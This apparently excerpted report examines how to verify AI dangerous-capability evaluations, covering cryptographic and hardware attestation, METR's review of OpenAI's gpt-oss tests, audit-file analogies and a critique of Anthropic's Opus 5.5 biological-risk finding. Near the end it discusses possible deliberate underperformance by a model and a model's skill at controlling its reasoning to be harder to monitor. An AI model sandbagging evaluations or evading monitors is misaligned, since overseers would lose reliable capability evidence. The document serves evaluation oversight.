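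The reviewer has to choose the sample from the complete inventory, and the developer must not know in advance which items will be chosen. The reviewer also needs enough skill to recognize an empty explanation, because a language model can now write a plausible one for every failed attempt in minutes.

### Proving that a test ran

Cryptography can replace some of the trust in the developer. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the private information behind it. Here the private information is the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The procedure has five steps:

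1. The developer converts the model into a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations.
2. It runs the model on the test questions in the normal way.
3. For each answer, it generates a proof that a model whose weights have a particular hash produced that output from that input.
4. It publishes the proofs with the score, and anyone can check them without seeing the weights.
5. A user can later challenge the developer to prove that an answer came from a model with the same hash.

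Generating the proofs is very slow. The largest language model that South and colleagues tested had about 250,000 parameters, tiny by current standards, and one proof took 2,781 seconds to generate and under 3 seconds to check. Generated text needs a separate proof for every token, so proving a 1,000-token answer would take about 32 days of computing, although many machines could share the work. South and colleagues acknowledge that the method is too slow for frontier models for now.

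*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) relies instead on hardware called a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The auditor loads the encrypted test code and questions, and the developer loads the encrypted model, so neither has to reveal them to the other. The environment runs the test and signs a statement linking hashes of the model, code and questions to the score, which is then added to a public log.

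This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof but still slow and expensive. In the prototype, a small Llama model wrote 1.84 tokens per second at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. At the slower speed, a million-token attempt would take more than six days. Schnabl and colleagues expect that processors designed for this could reduce the overhead to about five times. Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware's maker, which was Amazon in the prototype.

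Both methods prove roughly the same thing: this program ran on this model and gave this output. The program can be a bad one. Schnabl and colleagues' own scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, show how much that can matter:

| How the Llama model took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Compressed, in the sealed environment, with no example questions | 51.4% |
| The same run, leaving out answers that the grader couldn't read | 57.4% |
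| Uncompressed, on an ordinary graphics processor, with no example questions | 58.9% |
| Published score, with five example questions in the prompt | 66.7% |

South and colleagues write that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If 60% were a danger threshold, the sealed environment could issue a valid proof that the model scored 51.4%, even though its published score is well above the threshold. In that run, the grader couldn't read roughly a tenth of the answers, which is the kind of failure a careful evaluator would fix. The proof would also be equally valid with a token limit of 1 million or 50 million, because the limit is a setting in the program.

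The proofs still help guard against fabrication, and they can establish which model and which questions the evaluators used. If the auditor publishes the test code, a reader can also look up the prompt and token limit that produced the score. A developer can still select results by trying versions of a test privately and arranging a proof only for the one that gives a low score.

### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

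Someone still has to judge whether the program was good. In a confidential method review, a developer shows its unpublished methods to an outside expert, who publishes a conclusion.

METR did such a review in 2025, before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI explains in the model card that attackers could fine-tune the model to do harm once its weights were public. OpenAI therefore did its own malicious fine-tuning to see whether the model would reach the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. METR received a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from the same procedure on an earlier model, o4-mini, and then questioned OpenAI's researchers.

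METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent:

| What METR asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Further checks on ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols | Fixed problems that had inflated scores, and reran all the models |
| Fine-tuning on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added protocols into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Curves showing how biology and cyber scores change with computation | Published them for one evaluation |
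| The computation, expertise and data that a low-resource attacker would have | Defined its threat model in the paper |
| Refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, with refusals separated from real failures | Published graphs for a version trained only not to refuse, and described that training |
| Clear criteria for reaching High | Published none, but explained why it used ProtocolQA |

METR counted the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed. Its standard was fairly generous, since it had asked for computation curves in both biology and cybersecurity and got them for one evaluation. OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight. New tests were the largest part of the shortfall, as METR had recommended six and counted only two as implemented.

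The missing criteria matter most for judging the conclusion. When METR raised them again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the registration procedure, so an outsider can't check whether the thresholds would have constrained OpenAI's decision.

The review is good evidence of effort on the tests it covered, because OpenAI changed its data and reran its models in response. But OpenAI limited the review to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, so METR couldn't propose a slower but much better test. OpenAI also didn't ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was wise, or what an attacker with more resources could do.

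OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it removed a comparison between the draft paper and the published one at OpenAI's request. The comparison concerned OpenAI's response to the request about the criteria for High, the only urgent request that METR considered unfinished.

### OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5

A developer can also answer a reviewer's questions about facts that outside testing can't establish, such as whether the test questions were in the training data. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered for the GPT-5 evaluation. The answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading.

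An answer of this kind is most valuable when it is specific enough that an employee, a regulator or a later leak could contradict it. Readers of the GPT-5 report can't fully judge how specific the answers were. METR's Lucas Sato wrote in an online comment that the public version omits some details and specific language about the checklist, but that none of the omissions affected METR's conclusions.

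For its 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received updated answers to a questionnaire and access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version called "railfree". METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

With these assurances, the reader knows that a named organization has seen OpenAI's answers and staked its reputation on a conclusion. The reader still has to trust that OpenAI answered truthfully, that METR asked the right questions, and that nothing important was removed before publication. Direct access can reduce the need to trust OpenAI's answers, because a reviewer who can read the model's raw reasoning relies less on the developer's description of it.

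### How often audit files fall short

Financial auditors work under a similar arrangement. The public sees a short opinion on a company's accounts, and the evidence stays in a confidential file. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets rules for these files and inspects them. Its documentation rule, *AS 1215*, requires that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit be able to understand from the file what the team did and found, when the work was done, and who did and reviewed it.

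Other parts of the rule make selection and later editing harder:

- The file must include information on significant issues that contradicts the auditor's conclusion, and must document disagreements about final conclusions on significant matters.
- The team has 14 days after releasing its report to complete the file. After that, nobody may delete anything, and each addition needs a date, a name and a reason.
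- If the file doesn't show that the team carried out a procedure, an oral explanation is not enough by itself.

AI developers could adopt the same test by asking whether an experienced evaluator from another organization could tell from the file what the team tried, what failed and why it stopped.

Detailed rules have not made every audit sound. PCAOB inspectors record a serious deficiency when a firm issued its opinion without enough evidence to support it. In 2025, they found serious deficiencies in 13% of the 312 audits they inspected at the six largest US firms, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives rates of 8% for the four biggest firms combined, 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton. Smaller firms tend to do worse. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024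 Inspection Activities* (2025) estimated a rate of 39% for all inspected firms in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the regulator saw further improvement across a broad range of firms in 2025.

These figures don't give the deficiency rate for audits in general, because inspectors mostly choose audits they consider risky. The audited firm has no say in the choice. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports that inspectors chose 48 audits by risk and 12 at random, and a team examining particular topics chose 4. All three deficient audits were among the 48. Over three years, inspectors found deficiencies in 15% of the Deloitte audits they had chosen by risk and 7% of the others, though that 7% represents only three audits.

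A deficiency also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. None of Deloitte's three deficient audits led to a corrected opinion. An AI evaluation can likewise reach a true conclusion that its records don't support.

The rates also depend on the inspectors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions whether audits by the four biggest firms improved enough in one year to explain the rate's fall from 20% to 8%. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The suspicion that the regulator became more lenient is speculative, as the post acknowledges. Better audits and more lenient inspections would both lower the published rate, and the inspection process is confidential, so the public can't easily tell which happened.

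Auditors can also ask a bank to confirm how much money a company has on deposit. AI evaluators mostly lack such a check, because nobody can confirm a model's true ability outside a known-answer test. Even an evaluation file that passed the experienced-auditor test could therefore support a wrong conclusion.

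## A worked assessment of a 2026 system card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, and reported that the model has CB-1 capabilities (help with known chemical or biological weapons) but not CB-2 capabilities (help with novel ones). The CB-2 finding rules out a capability, so its strength depends on how hard the evaluators tried to elicit it.

This assessment grades the system card's executive summary, where Anthropic states the finding and its reasons in four sentences. The card's full section on chemical and biological tests may contain details that the summary leaves out, so the table below marks missing items "not in summary" instead of "absent". Readers would need to check the full section for those items before drawing any conclusion about the tests.

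### A finding that leans on an earlier model

Anthropic gives two reasons for placing Opus 5.5 below CB-2. The model "differed only modestly" from Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, and it did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Both reasons depend on Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, so if that assessment was wrong, the one for Opus 5.5 probably is too.

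Anthropic was not fully confident about the earlier models. In June, it placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The Mythos 5.1 card keeps the same judgment "with some uncertainty". The Opus 5.5 summary has no such qualification, so anyone who reads only the summary will think the finding is firmer than the earlier one it depends on.

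Comparing each model with the last one can also miss small increases that together cross the threshold. In July, Anthropic had cleared Claude Opus 5 partly because its chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 100, one model is at 88, and each of the next three is 5 points higher than the one before. Each differs only modestly from its predecessor, but the third reaches 103. Anthropic's other reason, that the weaknesses had not improved, is better because it compares Opus 5.5 with the threshold itself.

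The threshold is also narrower than "help with novel weapons" suggests. According to the Mythos 5.1 card, a model reaches CB-2 when it can functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing such weapons. Anthropic revised the threshold in 2026. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi argues that the revision made it strictly harder to reach, because help with any other obstacle no longer counts. thezvi also doubts that rare talent is the only obstacle that matters, since a well-funded state might succeed with second-tier virologists.

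A model can give dangerous help without crossing the CB-2 threshold. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

### Which evaluations carry the finding

The Opus 5.5 summary refers to "our evaluation portfolio" without naming the tests. The Mythos 5.1 card gives a good idea of what such a portfolio includes: evaluations run with people, automated tests for CB-1, and two automated tests for CB-2. One CB-2 test covers modeling and designing RNA sequences, and the other involves predictions about the protein shell of AAV, a virus widely used in gene therapy.

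The Mythos 5.1 finding probably depends mostly on the evaluations run with people. MCNAIR's outside review, *Review of the CB risk determination*, starts its assessment of the public evidence with Anthropic's dependence on human-intensive evaluations. According to MCNAIR, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated CB-2 test, the RNA task, in May.

Automated question sets have become less useful for ruling out biological risk. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight companies' biological evaluations for Epoch AI and found that models had rapidly reached the top of most public benchmarks. They treat a poor score as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score as highly ambiguous. Once models do well on a benchmark, a developer can no longer use it to rule out risk and needs a harder test.

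Ho and Berg also consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than the alternatives because its questions target practical know-how that people seldom write down. ProtocolQA, by contrast, asks a model to find errors that the test's designers inserted into published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

For CB-2, Anthropic has people try to produce a technical plan with the model's help. thezvi quotes a description of this exercise from Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The exercise had two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, with 16 participants in each and a limit of 16 hours. Graders rated the reports, including their feasibility out of 10, and estimated how long the work would have taken without the model.

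In the later card, graders estimated that the reports made with Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 15 days for those made with Mythos 5.2. If the Opus 5.5 teams also had 16 hours, or about two working days, the model made them roughly four times as fast. But no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, so these figures suggest that Opus 5.5 saved its users a lot of time in producing plans that the graders did not expect to work.

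### The completed checklist

The summary does not discuss its evaluations separately, so each mark in the middle column applies to the team exercise and both automated tests. The last column lists what is public about closely related models. Those details may not apply to Opus 5.5.

| Check | Opus 5.5 executive summary | What is public about related models |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Partly stated: the model's name, but not the checkpoint or the safeguards during these tests | Mythos 5.1: final snapshots "unless otherwise specified" |
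| Test version and number of runs | Not in summary | Mythos 5.1: names of the automated tests. Mythos 5.2: two team scenarios, 16 participants each |
| Elicitation | Not in summary | Mythos 5.2: teams had trouble with tools and product surfaces |
| Token budget and plateau | Not in summary | Mythos 5.2: a 16-hour limit for the teams |
| Evaluators and their time | Not in summary | Mythos 5.1: Anthropic ran most evaluations itself. Mythos 5.2: a team of phage experts wrote the best report |
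| Known-answer tests | Not in summary | Mythos 5.1: the card has a section on possible deliberate underperformance, a related concern |
| Outside review | Partly stated, but only for AI research ability | Mythos 5.1: MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence |

No row gets a full "stated", but four sentences leave little room to cover seven checks. The marks show what to look for in the full section, and they are not evidence that Anthropic did the work badly.

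The outside-review row needs the most care, because outside testing of the model does not necessarily support the CB-2 finding. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), says that outside evaluators, including Frontier Design and METR, tested the model before release. METR's work is no evidence either way about biology, because METR (2026) tested how the model might affect AI research, using five tasks and API access over 10 business days. METR adds that it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. A reader should find out whether Frontier Design tested chemical and biological ability at all.

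### Gaps that could reverse the conclusion

Faulty tools are the most concrete concern. Teams in the Mythos 5.2 exercise reported "significant operational issues" that came from particular products and tools, not necessarily from the model's own limits. If the Opus 5.5 teams had similar trouble, some of their low scores may be what METR calls spurious failures. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the complaint, and it could settle the matter by comparing the scores of teams that had these problems with those of teams that didn't.

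The time limit could matter just as much. A well-resourced group would have months, and five scientists working for a year put in about 10,000 hours. A team of two in a 16-hour exercise puts in 32. Extra time might let a team correct the model's mistakes, or it might make no difference if nobody on the team could recognize them. Scores after 4, 8 and 16 hours would show whether the plans were still improving when time ran out, just as a curve of success against tokens shows whether a model was still improving when it reached its token limit.

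The number of teams also limits the finding. Suppose the 16 participants in a scenario formed eight teams of two (the team size is invented) and none produced a workable plan. The 95% upper bound on a team's chance of success would still be about 31%. Combining two such scenarios would lower it to about 17%, if they were equally difficult. A state with several teams could accept a chance of success in that range.

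The finding also depends heavily on whether better elicitation could fix the weaknesses that Anthropic considers disqualifying. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic attributed Opus 5's shortfall to unproductive checking of its own work and a tendency to over-engineer. A better prompt or scaffold might reduce both. Anthropic described a different weakness in Mythos 5.2, which cited research of only shallow relevance and overestimated the novelty of small variations. Such failures of judgment are probably harder to fix with a prompt. If the weaknesses in Opus 5.5 are mostly fixable, the finding is only as reliable as the evaluators' attempts to fix them. The full section should therefore explain what the evaluators tried.

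The safeguards setting could also reverse the result, but this is less likely. Anthropic had a helpful-only version of Opus 5.5, which it used to test the model's ability to run influence campaigns, so it could have used that version for biology too. A single sentence in the full section could confirm this.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out. Anthropic found no instances of it when monitoring Mythos 5.1. But it also rated Mythos 5.1 as one of its most capable models at controlling what they write in their extended thinking, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

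### Gaps that could not

Missing details about the CB-1 tests, such as example questions or margins of error, would not affect the CB-2 finding much, because Anthropic already treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and better elicitation could only confirm that. The participants' names don't matter either, as long as Anthropic describes their expertise.

The lack of a laboratory trial matters less when assessing help to a well-resourced team than when assessing help to amateurs. Ho and Berg write that people who doubt AI can help amateurs make biological weapons point to amateurs' lack of hands-on skill and laboratories. Written tests measure neither obstacle well. A well-resourced team would already have technicians and equipment, so a written exercise comes closer to measuring what it might lack.

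Nobody builds what the teams propose, so the feasibility scores are expert opinions about written plans. A laboratory trial would still help with this problem. However, Ho and Berg point out that a trial could overstate the help a model gives if the task is too simple or the organizers supply the equipment, and understate it if the trial is short or the participants are less determined than real attackers. The 16-hour exercise could also err in either direction.

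A mistaken rule-out would also have limited consequences for ordinary users, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards it had applied to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the public versions of its Mythos models. The finding matters more where those safeguards are weaker. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that organizations can apply to a verification program if the safeguards impede their biological research. The finding would also matter if someone stole the model.

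### The disclosure that would help most

A reader can't tell whether a score of 3 out of 10 is low without knowing what a workable plan would score. Anthropic could find out by giving the graders a known-answer test, in which they also score some plans that specialists had already carried out successfully in a harmless project. These plans should have the same format and length as the others, and the graders shouldn't know which ones they are.

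If the proven plans scored 8 or 9, Opus 5.5's maximum of 3 would be strong evidence that it cannot replace such specialists. If the proven plans scored 4, perhaps because graders are harsh on any short report, the model's best plans would be close to expert level.

Suppose a reader starts with a 20% belief that the model meets CB-2. If the exercise would give a model at that level a score above 3 in 90% of cases, the low scores reduce the reader's belief to about 2%:

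(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2%.

If it would do so in 40% of cases, the belief falls only to 13%. Scores for the proven plans would help a reader decide which of these figures is more accurate, but they wouldn't show whether the teams had got the model's best performance.

Anthropic should also publish the result that would have triggered CB-2, as thezvi asked, but a trigger is hard to judge without a reference point. In 2025 Anthropic published a trigger for a trial that measured how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. It set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the performance of people who had only the internet. Ho and Berg noticed that those people scored 25%, so the trigger was apparently 125%, and Anthropic did not explain in the card whether scores could exceed 100%.

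Ho and Berg could raise that objection only because Anthropic had published the number. They credited the company with ten biological evaluations of Opus 4, compared with four in OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini, and with more concrete thresholds. They also thought Anthropic was largely right to add protections to Opus 4 even though the tests had not proved the danger. Anthropic's 2026 cards also have strengths. The Mythos 5.1 card separates automated tests for CB-1 from those for CB-2, so a reader can tell which results apply to which threshold. The Opus 5.5 summary explains the finding by citing what the model does badly, which other experts can check if they get access to the model.

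### A finding in the other direction

In September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) dates the company's post on the model's critical capabilities to September 1. Most of the gaps in the table would matter little for this finding, because a small token budget or a poor scaffold could only have made the model look weaker than it is. Critical is also the top level in OpenAI's framework, so the company has no higher threshold to rule out.

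The main question about the Astra finding is whether the successes were real. A false success would do less harm than a missed danger, since it would mainly lead OpenAI to restrict a model more than it needed to. Anthropic made the opposite kind of cybersecurity claim in the Opus 5.5 summary, writing that it saw "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities. To judge that claim, a reader needs answers to every question in the table.
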